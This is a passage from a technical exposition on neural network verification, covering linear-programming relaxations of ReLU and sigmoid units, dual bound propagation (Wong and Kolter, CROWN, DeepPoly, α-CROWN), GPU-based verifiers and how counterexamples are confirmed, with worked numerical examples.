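The recent method most similar to Thrun's is probably the one in *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026). It looks for all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs in networks with polynomial activation functions. It alternates for several rounds between computing ranges forward through the layers and shrinking them backward from the output. To carry a range back through an activation function, it first checks that the function is monotonic on that range. It then narrows down the matching pre-activation by halving an interval 60 times, and takes the outer end of the interval that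 remains. The new range may therefore be slightly too wide, but it never excludes a valid value. If a range becomes empty, the method discards that part of the input space.

Thrun solves linear programs, but Albool and Shoukry treat each weighted sum separately, which can give looser bounds. In the example with t = 2.5, a linear program can add x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0.5 to get x1 ≥ 0.5. Taking one inequality at a time, and repeating until nothing changes, gives only x1 ≥ 0. To recover some of the lost precision, their method also applies a linear bound that covers the whole network, much as Clip-and-Verify does, and divides the parts that remain undecided.

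## One linear program for the whole network

Thrun expected a method covering several layers at once to need non-linear optimisation. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used a linear program instead. The program encodes the weights of every layer exactly and replaces each ReLU with a few linear inequalities, which allow every value the ReLU can produce and some it can't.

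Each hidden unit gets two variables, z for its pre-activation and h for its activation. The limits of the input box become constraints unchanged, and each weighted sum becomes an equation, such as z1 = x1 + x2. The h variables of one layer also appear in the equations of the next layer, so the program keeps relations between units that are lost when each unit is described only by its own range. Only the link between a unit's z and its h still needs a linear description.

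### Replacing the kink with a triangle

Take an unstable unit, whose pre-activation lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Over this range the graph of the ReLU has two straight pieces, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). No point of the graph lies below the line h = 0 or the line h = z. No point lies above the straight line that joins the two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). That line climbs by u over a distance of u - l, so its slope is u/(u - l). This gives three inequalities:

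h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

These constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so many papers call this the triangle relaxation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) credits it to Ehlers.

No other linear inequalities in z and h can enclose the graph more tightly than the triangle. The feasible set of a linear program is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A convex set that contains the graph must contain all three corners, so it must also contain the triangle's sides and interior. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this for any bounded activation function in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The smallest convex set containing the graph lies between the highest convex function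 on or below the graph and the lowest concave function on or above it.

The triangle is the smallest set only when a unit is described by its own z and h alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found tighter inequalities that also involve the activations that feed into the unit.

Some units need no triangle. If l is zero or more, the unit is active throughout the region and h = z is exact. If u is zero or less, the unit is always inactive and h = 0 is exact. A verifier must check for these cases before applying the formula for the upper line. With l = 1 and u = 2, the formula would give h ≤ 2(z - 1), which caps h at 0 when z = 1, although the true activation is 1. The program would then exclude values that the network produces, so its proofs could not be trusted.

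The size of the program grows in proportion to the number of units. The program for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden units, has 600 variables besides the inputs and outputs, and at most 900 inequalities for the ReLUs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe such programs as relatively easy to solve in practice.

### When the minimum margin is positive

Suppose we run an input from the region through the network and write down every pre-activation z and activation h. These numbers satisfy all the equations, and each pair of z and h lies on the graph of a ReLU and therefore inside its triangle. So every input in the region corresponds to a feasible point of the program with the same margin, which means the program's minimum margin can't be higher than the true minimum over the region.

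If the minimum is positive, the class beats that rival at every input in the region. Salman and colleagues solve one such program for each rival class, and the property holds if all the minimums are positive. An ACAS Xu network with five advisories requires four programs.

A minimum of zero or less leaves the case undecided, because the point that attains it may lie inside a triangle but off the graph.

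### The example network

Interval arithmetic puts both pre-activations of the two-input network between -2 and 2. The upper line for each unit therefore has slope 2/4, and the full program is:

minimise t - h1 - h2

subject to z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2

-1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1 and h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2

The margin is smallest when h1 and h2 are as large as possible, so only the upper lines matter. Adding them, as in the clipping example, gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3, so the margin is at least t - 3. Interval arithmetic gave only t - 4 because it does not account for x2 canceling out.

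With t = 3.5, the linear program gives a minimum margin of 0.5, which proves the case that interval arithmetic could not prove. With t = 2.5, it gives -0.5, so the result is inconclusive, although the true minimum is 0.5.

The program attains its minimum at, for example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Both pre-activations are 1 there, so a forward pass gives h1 = h2 = 1, but the triangles allow each activation to rise to 1.5. These two errors of 0.5 account for the whole difference between the program's minimum, t - 3, and the true minimum, t - 2.

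In the plot of h1 against h2, interval arithmetic allowed the whole square from 0 to 2. The linear program cuts off the corner beyond the line h1 + h2 = 3, leaving a pentagon with an area of 3.5. The pairs that the network can produce fill a triangle with an area of 2. The program therefore removes only a quarter of the impossible pairs, but these include the worst one, (2, 2).

### The network where separate layers failed

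Thrun's analysis stalled on the network with a = ReLU(x1 + 1), b = ReLU(x2 + 1) and c = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2), whose margin is 0.5 - (a + b - c). All three pre-activations are at least zero throughout the region, so the linear program needs no triangles. It contains these equations:

a = x1 + 1

b = x2 + 1

c = x1 + x2 + 2

Substituting them into the margin leaves 0.5, which is the program's minimum and proves the property. In this program the three variables must come from the same x1 and x2, so the mismatch between layers that stalled Thrun's analysis can't occur.

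Neither method is always better, at least when the ranges l and u come from the input box alone. The whole-network program proves this case and Thrun's analysis doesn't. In the first example with t = 2.5, only Thrun's analysis proves the property, because it uses the assumed violation to shrink the ranges. The linear program builds its triangles from ranges computed without using the property.

### Sigmoids, max-pooling and other functions

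The same approach works for activation functions other than the ReLU, including the sigmoid in Thrun's networks. The sigmoid is smooth, curving upward for negative z and downward for positive z. *Improved Branch and Bound* derives the smallest convex set containing its graph. If the curve at u is at least as steep as the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, that line is the upper boundary. Otherwise, the upper boundary is a straight line from the left end to the point where it is tangent to the curve, followed by the curve up to u. The lower boundary follows by the same reasoning.

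A linear program can't contain a curved boundary, so tangents replace the curved part. For a sigmoid with z between -2 and 2, the line from the left end touches the curve near z = 0.92. Rounded to loosen the bound slightly, this line gives h ≤ 0.204·z + 0.528. The tangent at z = 2 adds h ≤ 0.105·z + 0.671, which is tighter near the right end. More tangents would follow the curve more closely but would also add more inequalities.

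The construction is simpler when the whole range lies on one side of zero. For tanh, a similar function, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the curve on negative z from above by the line joining its endpoints and from below by the tangent at the midpoint.

Functions with several straight pieces resemble the ReLU. Hard tanh equals z between -1 and 1 and is constant elsewhere, so its graph has two kinks. The smallest convex set around the graph is a triangle if the range of z includes one kink and a trapezoid if it includes both. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) extends verification to more functions of this kind. For smooth functions with less regular shapes, such as Mish, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) first fits a function made of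 straight pieces. It then extends this fit into an upper and a lower envelope and derives the linear bounds from them.

Max-pooling is harder because it takes several inputs and returns the largest. Many image networks use it to keep the strongest signal from a small patch. If one input's lower limit is at least as high as every other input's upper limit, the output always equals that input. For the other cases, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found no agreed standard relaxation.

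Ehlers requires the output d to be at least as large as each input. For the upper bound, he uses:

d ≤ (sum of the inputs) - (sum of their lower limits) + (largest lower limit)

This holds because d equals one of the inputs, and the others are at least at their lower limits. Salman and colleagues state that these linear constraints are not optimal, contrary to Ehlers' claim that they are the tightest possible. A small example shows that Salman and colleagues are right. Suppose one input lies between 0 and 1 and the other, c2, lies between 0 and 2. When both inputs equal 1, their maximum is 1, but Ehlers' bound allows d to be 2. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) has a formula that gives d ≤ 1 + c2/2 for these ranges, which lowers the limit to 1.5.

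### Where the ranges come from

All these relaxations depend on a good range for each pre-activation. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) developed the tightest possible relaxation of a single sigmoid, but with infinite ranges it becomes a useless box that only restricts the activation to between 0 and 1.

For the ReLU, a formula shows how much a tighter range helps. The triangle's base runs from l to 0 and its height is u, so its area is -l·u/2. The largest error is at the kink, z = 0, where the true activation is 0 and the upper line allows -l·u/(u - l). Keeping u at 2 and raising l gives:

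| Range of z | Upper line | Error allowed at z = 0 | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 to 2 | 0.5·z + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| -1 to 2 | 0.667·z + 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 |
| -0.5 to 2 | 0.8·z + 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 2 | z | 0 | 0 |

Each triangle lies inside the ones above it, so tightening a range can never weaken the program.

Interval arithmetic gives a first set of ranges with very little computation. In the first hidden layer, it gives the exact range of each pre-activation, because each input occurs only once in the weighted sum and can vary independently within the box. From the second layer on, its ranges are usually too wide.

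The linear program can improve these ranges. To find the range of a unit in the second layer, a verifier takes the first-layer part of the program and uses the unit's pre-activation as the objective. Minimising it gives l and maximising it gives u. Once the whole second layer has its ranges, the verifier can draw that layer's triangles and move on to the third. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) also works from input to output, since bounds pass in that direction. The new ranges are safe for the same reason that a positive margin is a proof. The program contains every true activation, so no true pre-activation can fall outside the minimum and maximum it gives.

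Suppose the example network had another hidden unit, with activation ReLU(h1 + h2 - 3.5). Interval arithmetic puts its pre-activation between -3.5 and 0.5, so the unit would count as unstable. But solving the linear program has already shown that h1 + h2 is at most 3, so the pre-activation is at most -0.5. The unit is therefore always inactive, and its activation can be set to 0 without a triangle relaxation.

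The drawback is that this takes two linear programs for each hidden unit, or up to 600 for an ACAS Xu network. The programs for later layers are also larger because they include all the earlier layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) finds that the method scales badly with network depth and size. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of units. The programs within a layer don't depend on each other, so the team could run them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

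Computing exact ranges would take even more work. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a method that keeps the kink of each ReLU by adding a variable that can only be 0 or 1. This turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially longer to solve. *An analysis of optimization problems* reports that the time spent on such programs quickly outweighs the time they save later, and uses linear programs instead.

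### Using the property to tighten the ranges

Ehlers also brings back the main strength of Thrun's analysis, which is that assuming a violation of the property can tighten ranges in every layer. After building the first program from interval arithmetic, he adds the opposite of the property as another constraint. He then minimises and maximises each unit's value over the whole network, builds smaller triangles from the results, and repeats. Unlike in Thrun's analysis, each program contains all the layers at once.

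In the example network with t = 2.5, the added constraint is h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. Neither activation can exceed 2, so the linear programs give each a lower bound of 0.5. A ReLU with a positive activation is active, so the exact equations h1 = z1 and h2 = z2 can replace both triangles. Then h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts the constraint and proves that class A wins everywhere.

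The same two rounds are enough for every t above 2, because each activation must be at least t - 2, which is positive. That includes t = 2.01, where Thrun's analysis needed 101 sweeps. In the whole-network program, any positive lower limit on the activations removes the triangles and therefore all the error.

A lecture by Ehlers (2019), *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, works through a network in which the assumed behaviour can occur. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is y = ReLU(3·x1 - x2) + ReLU(2·x2 - x1), and the added constraint is y ≥ 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives y an upper limit of 5. The first round of linear programs reduces this limit to 3.585, raises the lower limit of x1 from 0 to 0.31, and shows that the first ReLU must be active. The second round uses an equation instead of the triangle for that unit, which reduces the upper limit of y to 3.258 and raises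 the lower limit of x1 to 0.68. Further rounds cannot end in a contradiction, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 3, but the part of the input region still in question is already less than a third of its original size.

Ehlers built this procedure into a verifier called Planet. It repeats the tightening until the limits change by less than 1 in total, or until it has made 5,000 updates and updated every unit at least three times. If the question is still open, Planet searches the combinations of active and inactive units.

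Ehlers tested how much the linear constraints help on 500 problems about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each problem asks whether small changes to the six input values can change the prediction. Two solvers, Gurobi and Yices, took too long to be practical when given only the exact description of the network. Adding Planet's linear constraints made both much faster, and Gurobi was then faster than Planet itself on most problems. All three programs also search through cases, so their times don't measure the linear program alone. But the two solvers were the same in both runs, so the speedup must come from the added constraints.

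Planet also handled a network with 1,341 nodes that recognises handwritten digits. It took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the brightness of the pixels in an image of a 3 by up to 8%, with those near the edge held fixed, could not make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, it gave no answer within four hours. The wider box produces wider ranges and larger triangles, which probably left many more cases to search.

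A linear program can also describe regions that aren't boxes, because it can include any linear constraint on the inputs. Ehlers used such constraints to model smudges on scanned paper, which change the brightness gradually. He required the changes at neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5% of the brightness scale, instead of limiting the change at each pixel. Many pixels could therefore change a lot. Planet proved in about nine minutes that no such smudge makes the network classify this 3 as a 4.

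## Getting the same bounds without an LP solver

The linear program for the two-input network contains ten inequalities, but the proof that the margin is at least t - 3 needs only three of them. An LP solver finds those three by a general search. Many verifiers instead make one pass from the network's output back to its input, which takes far less computation and sometimes gives the same bound.

### A proof as a sum of inequalities

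With z1 and z2 written out in terms of the inputs, the three inequalities are:

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2

h2 ≤ (x1 - x2 + 2)/2

x1 ≤ 1

The first two are the upper lines of the triangles, and the third is one side of the input box. Adding all three gives h1 + h2 + x1 ≤ x1 + 3. The x1 cancels, which leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 3, so the margin t - h1 - h2 is at least t - 3. Anyone can check this sum by hand, and an independent program can check the corresponding sum for a large network.

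The same kind of proof works for any linear program. We multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number, called its multiplier, and add the results. No inequality changes direction, so the sum holds at every feasible point. An equation may have a multiplier of either sign. Suppose the program minimises c·v, where v lists the variables, subject to the inequalities aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ. If the multipliers yᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy Σ yᵢaᵢ = -c, then c·v ≥ -Σ yᵢbᵢ. In the example, three multipliers are 1 and the other seven are 0.

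Finding the multipliers that give the highest lower bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. The original program is called the primal. Any valid multipliers give a valid bound, but some give weaker bounds than others. For example, interval arithmetic's bound, t - 4, corresponds to adding two more inequalities to the sum, x2 ≤ 1 and -x2 ≤ 1, each with the multiplier 1/2. Together these contribute 0 ≤ 1, which lowers the bound by 1.

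If the primal has a minimum, the best multipliers give a lower bound equal to it. In the example, the primal attains t - 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, so no multipliers could prove a higher bound.

A method that works with the dual's multipliers can also stop at any time and keep the best lower bound it has found. In the primal, the margin at a feasible point is only an upper bound on the minimum, so it proves nothing about the region until the solver reaches the minimum.

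### Wong and Kolter's backward pass

The first aim of this approach was to train networks whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input (Wong and Kolter, 2017, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*). Such training requires a bound for every training example at every step, which is far too many linear programs to solve. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has the form of a network very similar to the one used in backpropagation, the standard procedure that works backwards from the output to calculate how much each unit affects the result.

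Their pass carries one number for each unit. The number is positive if raising the unit's value lowers the margin. Between layers, the pass multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds them up, as backpropagation does. At a ReLU there are four cases:

- If the unit is always active, the number stays the same.
- If the unit is always inactive, the number becomes 0.
- If the unit is unstable and the number is positive, the pass multiplies it by u/(u - l), the slope of the triangle's upper line.
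- If the unit is unstable and the number is negative, the pass multiplies it by a slope α, which may be anything from 0 to 1.

In the example network, raising h1 or h2 by 1 lowers the margin by 1, so both numbers start at 1. Both upper lines have slope 1/2, so multiplying by the slopes gives 1/2 for each. Passing these back through the weights gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for x1 and 1/2 - 1/2 = 0 for x2. Each upper line has height 1 at z = 0, so the two lines lower the bound from t to t - 2. The box allows x1 to be as high as 1, which lowers the bound by another 1, to t - 3. This equals the LP's minimum and takes a few multiplications to compute.

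Any α between 0 and 1 gives valid multipliers. Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u - l) rather than optimising it, so the lower line is parallel to the upper one.

They tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to a tenth of the brightness scale. For an ordinarily trained network with a test error of 1.07%, the bound proved the correct class for none of the test images. They then trained a network to improve the bound itself. Its test error was 1.80%, and the bound proved the correct class for all but 5.82% of the images. An attack made this network fail on 4.11%, so only 1.71% remained undecided. Much of the difference comes from the networks themselves, because the same attack made the first one fail on 81.68% of the images, and no method could have proved the correct class for those.

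The pass needs a range for every hidden unit before it can use the triangles. Wong and Kolter compute these ranges layer by layer, applying the same method to each hidden unit as if it were the output. This takes an additional pass for each unstable unit, which they describe as the part that scales worst.

### Substituting lines back to the input

Two other teams reached almost the same calculation without starting from the dual. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which DeepSRGR later refined. Both methods keep one upper line and one lower line for each unit. The triangle has two lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but carrying both back through many layers could produce a very large number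 of inequalities.

To find a lower bound on the margin, the method writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. It then replaces each activation by a line:

- If the coefficient is positive, it uses the unit's lower line.
- If the coefficient is negative, it uses the unit's upper line.

This gives an expression in the pre-activations of that layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. The method collects terms and repeats the step until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, the method swaps the two lines.

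The last step is to minimise a linear expression a1·x1 + ... + an·xn + b over the input box. The interval-arithmetic rule for weighted sums gives this minimum exactly, since each input now occurs only once. If the box has centre c and extends ε in each direction, the result is:

a·c + b - ε(|a1| + ... + |an|)

For a round region instead of a box, a different norm of the coefficient vector *a* replaces the sum of absolute values, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* explains. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, also use the corner where the minimum occurs. The signs of the coefficients identify this corner without extra computation, and a forward pass there may reveal a real violation.

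Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network whose first layer is the same as in the example used here. It adds a second hidden layer with g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and g2 = ReLU(h1 - h2), and its outputs are g1 + g2 + 1 and g2. To find the highest value of the first output, DeepPoly starts with the second layer. It has already found that h1 + h2 lies between 0 and 3, so g1 equals h1 + h2. It has also found that h1 - h2 lies between -2 and 2, so g2 ≤ (h1 - h2)/2 + 1. Substituting both gives:

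g1 + g2 + 1 ≤ 1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2

Both coefficients are positive, so the upper lines of h1 and h2 come next:

1.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4

Over the box, the right side is at most 5.5. The true maximum is 5, and interval arithmetic gives 7.

The method has to collect terms before it chooses a line, as h2 shows. The weight from h2 to the second unit of the next layer is -1, but its total coefficient is 0.5 because h2 also raises g1. Salman and colleagues warn that the choice of line depends on the sign of this total coefficient, not the sign of a single weight.

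The task in this example is to prove that the first output is always larger than the second. Their ranges, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, overlap, so the ranges alone don't prove it. But g2 cancels out of the difference between the outputs, leaving g1 + 1, which equals h1 + h2 + 1. With the lower lines h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, the difference is at least 1, which is its exact minimum. The lower lines h1 ≥ z1 and h2 ≥ z2 are equally valid, but they allow h1 + h2 to be as low as -2, which makes g1 unstable. If g1 also gets the lower line with slope 1, the lower bound on the difference is only -1, which is too low for the proof.

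### Which lower line to choose

For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line α·z lies on or below the ReLU, so h ≥ α·z. This inequality is the sum of α times h ≥ z and 1 - α times h ≥ 0. The slope is therefore a multiplier, and choosing it means choosing part of a dual solution. With the same slopes, substitution gives the same bound as Wong and Kolter's pass.

CROWN and DeepPoly choose whichever slope, 0 or 1, gives the smaller area between the two lines. That area is u(u - l)/2 for slope 0 and -l(u - l)/2 for slope 1, so the slope is 1 when u > -l and 0 when u < -l. When u = -l, CROWN uses 1 and DeepPoly uses 0.

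The area depends only on l and u, but the best slope also depends on what the rest of the network does with the same value. Suppose that z lies between -2 and 2 and that the margin is ReLU(z) - z/2. (An additional unit that is always active can supply the second term.) This margin equals |z|/2, so its minimum is 0. Substituting the lower line gives (α - 1/2)·z, whose minimum over the range is -2·|α - 1/2|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give -1, while slope 1/2 gives the exact value. Other margins favour other slopes:

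| Margin | True minimum | Bound with slope 0 | Bound with slope 1/2 | Bound with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| ReLU(z) - z/2 | 0 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| ReLU(z) - z | 0 | -2 | -1 | 0 |

The linear program finds the true minimum in all three rows because it includes both lower lines and can combine them in any proportion. In the two-input example, the slope of the lower line makes no difference because the margin t - h1 - h2 has only negative coefficients on h1 and h2, so minimizing it never uses the lower lines.

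Wong and Kolter's fixed slope is 1/2 for this range, so it does best in the middle row, but on trained networks the area rule does better on average. Zhang and colleagues measured how large a box around an image each method could verify. On two large networks, CROWN verified boxes 21% and 26% wider than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, but took roughly twice the computing time. CROWN also handled networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on a single processor core. On networks small enough to compare the two, solving linear programs took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN.

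Salman and colleagues compared Wong and Kolter's fixed slope, which takes little computation, with the linear program on an ordinarily trained digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units. When each pixel could change by 0.02, the fixed-slope bound failed on 35.11% of the test images and the linear program on 26.41%. For a network of the same shape trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and a larger change of 0.1, the figures were 18.32% and 17.24%. Part of the difference arose because the team also used linear programs to tighten the range of every hidden unit. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

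### Optimising the slopes

A verifier can search for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with gradient steps, the same technique used to train networks. The method, now known as α-CROWN, starts from slopes chosen by a quick rule and computes the bound. It then calculates how the bound changes with each slope and moves every slope in the direction that raises it. Any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 is set to the nearest limit.

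For ReLU(z) - z/2, a search that starts at slope 0 gives an initial bound of -1. The bound rises by 2 for each unit of slope, so a step to 0.3 raises it to -0.4, and further steps bring it close to 0. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the search can stop early with a less precise bound.

With fixed ranges for the hidden units, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program. If gradient steps don't find those slopes, α-CROWN's bound is slightly looser. But when the ranges aren't fixed, α-CROWN can do better than the linear program in practice, because the ranges of later units also depend on the slopes of earlier ones. Raising a slope can tighten a later unit's range, which shrinks that unit's triangle. A linear program can't adjust the ranges while it runs, since treating l and u as variables would make the constraints non-linear.

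The effect appears in a small network with one input x between -2 and 2. Its first layer produces p = ReLU(x) - x/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The next layer contains g = ReLU(p) and k = ReLU(p + 1), and the margin is k - g - 0.8. Both g and k are always active, so the margin is (p + 1) - p - 0.8 = 0.2 everywhere.

With slope 0 or 1 for the first ReLU, the computed range of p is -1 to 1. This makes g unstable, with the upper line (p + 1)/2. A linear program built on these ranges allows p = 0 and g = 0.5, where the margin is -0.3, so the case stays undecided. Slope 1/2 raises the lower limit of p to 0. Then g is stable and needs no triangle relaxation, and the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.2.

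This does not make linear programs weaker in principle. A linear program given the better range would also return 0.2, and a separate linear program minimising p would have found that range. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, too, the optimised bound soon became tighter than the bound from the linear program built on the first ranges, but a new linear program built on the optimised ranges was slightly tighter still.

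### When the primal and the dual agree

For ReLU networks, the best multipliers give a bound equal to the minimum of the linear program, by the ordinary duality theorem. Sigmoid networks need a separate argument because the smallest convex set around a sigmoid's graph has curved sides, and in convex problems with curved constraints the best dual bound can be lower than the primal minimum.

Salman and colleagues proved that no such gap occurs under mild conditions. The input region must be convex, as every box is. Each unit must have a fixed range, over which its upper and lower boundaries have limited steepness (a finite Lipschitz constant). The usual theorem has a stricter condition, that some point satisfies all the curved inequalities with room to spare. A network may have no such point. For example, a unit's pre-activation may always be -1 while the computed range is -1 to 1. Every feasible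 point then sits at the left corner of the triangle, where the upper and lower bounds meet and leave no room.

They also considered a version of the dual that looks stronger, in which the multipliers apply to the exact activation functions instead of their relaxations. Its best bound equals that of the tightest relaxation that treats each activation function separately. The theorem that proves this requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same pre-activation, which holds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers and for max-pooling layers whose patches do not overlap.

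Both results assume fixed ranges, so they don't conflict with α-CROWN's success against linear programs that use looser ranges. They do mean that, for given ranges, better multipliers cannot prove more than the best relaxation of this kind allows. Proving more requires tighter ranges, inequalities that link several units, or splitting the problem into cases.

### What graphics processors add

A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Bound propagation suits a GPU well because, like training, it mostly involves multiplying tables of numbers, and the GPU can process many regions together. LP solvers benefit much less from a GPU. Li and colleagues describe them as typically limited to the main processor, so a verifier that does the rest of its work on a GPU has to wait for them to finish. Xu and colleagues found that computing a bound on a GPU, even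 with repeated gradient steps, can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

They tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. They compared it with BaBSR, a verifier that splits undecided problems into cases by a similar rule but solves a linear program for each case. On the deepest network, the average time fell from 2,855 to 82 seconds and the share of unfinished problems from 54.0% to 1.6%.

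Without linear programs, the average time on the easiest problems fell from 522.5 to 11.9 seconds, although the number of cases rose from 585 to 2,589. Each case took about 0.005 seconds instead of 0.9. The hardest problems for the same network took 634 seconds on average, almost the same as the 628 seconds for a rival GPU method that also avoided LP solvers. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from dropping the solver rather than from α-CROWN in particular.

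The linear program still has one advantage after such a division. If a case assumes that one unit is active and another inactive, the program includes both assumptions as constraints and can detect when no input satisfies both. Plain bound propagation uses the assumptions only to replace the two ReLUs with straight lines, so it may keep computing bounds for a case that cannot occur. Xu and colleagues therefore kept an LP solver for cases where bound propagation made no further progress.

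### Linear bound propagation in 2026

The method remains central to the field. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on generating efficient verifier code, calls DeepPoly one of the most widely used methods of its kind. α,β-CROWN again placed first at the 2026 competition. According to its team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it uses gradient steps to optimise the ranges of the hidden layers and the final bound together. It works on convolutional networks, recurrent networks and Transformers (the networks behind language models), and supports functions such as tanh, sigmoid and max-pooling.

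The β in the name stands for another set of multipliers. When the verifier assumes that a unit is active or inactive, it gives that assumption a multiplier of zero or more, which it optimises alongside the slopes. The assumption then contributes to the bound as any other inequality would, without an LP solver.

Ten of the 13 tools listed in the competition report, including the top eight, ran on machines with a GPU. This alone doesn't show that the hardware decided the ranking, since the tools also differ in their methods. Solvers are still in use. α,β-CROWN needs the commercial solver Gurobi for some benchmarks, and on smaller networks it can pass the ranges found by α-CROWN to a mixed-integer program.

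Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extend bound propagation to a network that steers a moving system, the kind of loop that proofs about single ACAS Xu advisories leave out. They bound the equations of motion above and below with linear functions, then chain the network and the motion together over several time steps. Back-substitution runs through the whole chain as if it were one deep network, which preserves relations between steps that computing a separate range for each step would lose.

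## What counts as a disproof

A positive lower bound on the margin proves the property, but a negative one doesn't disprove it. To disprove it, a verifier has to find an input in the region that the network assigns to a different class.

### "Not always A" and "never A"

A counterexample refutes the statement "every input in the region gets class A." It doesn't prove the much stronger claim that no input in the region gets class A. Two small input regions of the example network, with t = 1.5, show the difference. In both, x2 lies between -0.1 and 0.1, and x1 is large enough to keep both hidden units active, so the margin of A is 1.5 - 2·x1.

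- If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1, the margin runs from 0.5 down to -0.5. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample, but (0.5, 0) gets class A.
- If x1 lies between 0.8 and 1, the margin runs from -0.1 down to -0.5, and no input gets class A.

The input (1, 0) lies in both regions, so we can't use it to determine whether A wins elsewhere. To prove that A never wins in a region, we need an upper limit on the margin that holds throughout it. In the smaller region, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.7 for both h1 and h2, so the margin is at most 0.1, which is inconclusive. A linear program that maximises the margin also uses the relation h1 + h2 = 2·x1, so the sum of h1 and h2 is at least 1.6. The margin is therefore at most -0.1, and A never wins in the smaller region.

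Katz and colleagues proved statements of both types about the ACAS Xu networks' "clear of conflict" advisory, which lets the aircraft keep its course. The networks always give this advisory if the intruder is far enough away, and never give it if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

With several classes, proving "never A" can take fewer linear programs than proving "always A". With five advisories, a verifier needs four programs to prove that A always wins, because it has to rule out each rival separately. Proving that A never wins takes only one program, which requires A to at least tie with all its rivals at the same input. If that program is infeasible, A wins nowhere in the region.

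In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues turn single counterexamples into whole regions of them. They collect misclassified inputs with an attack, fit a box around them, and shrink the box until a verifier proves that the network assigns the same wrong class to every input in it. When the changes are to pixel brightness, each shrinking step solves a linear program that keeps the box's total width as large as possible while raising the lower bound on the wrong class's margin. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, one box contained about 10^573 misclassified images, and the method took about two minutes.

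A failed proof doesn't settle whether the whole region gets one class. With t = 2.5, the linear program's minimum over the full square is -0.5, yet A wins everywhere. Verifiers therefore split the problem and try again when the bound is negative. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a negative bound leads to the answer "false" only after the splitting has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive.

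### Testing the input that the linear program returns

When a proof fails, the solver still returns the input at which the relaxed margin is smallest, and this input is a natural candidate for a counterexample. We discard the activations in the solution and run the network on the input.

In the example network with t = 1.5, the linear program reaches its minimum of -1.5 at (1, 0). A forward pass at that point gives a margin of -0.5, so (1, 0) is a real counterexample and the property is false.

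With t = 2.5, the program returns the same input with a minimum of -0.5. The forward pass now gives +0.5, so class A wins there. Researchers call such a candidate a spurious counterexample, and the case stays undecided. (The solver could also return another point on the edge x1 = 1, since the program has the same minimum all along it. The true margin is t - 2 all along it too, so the result of the test would not change.)

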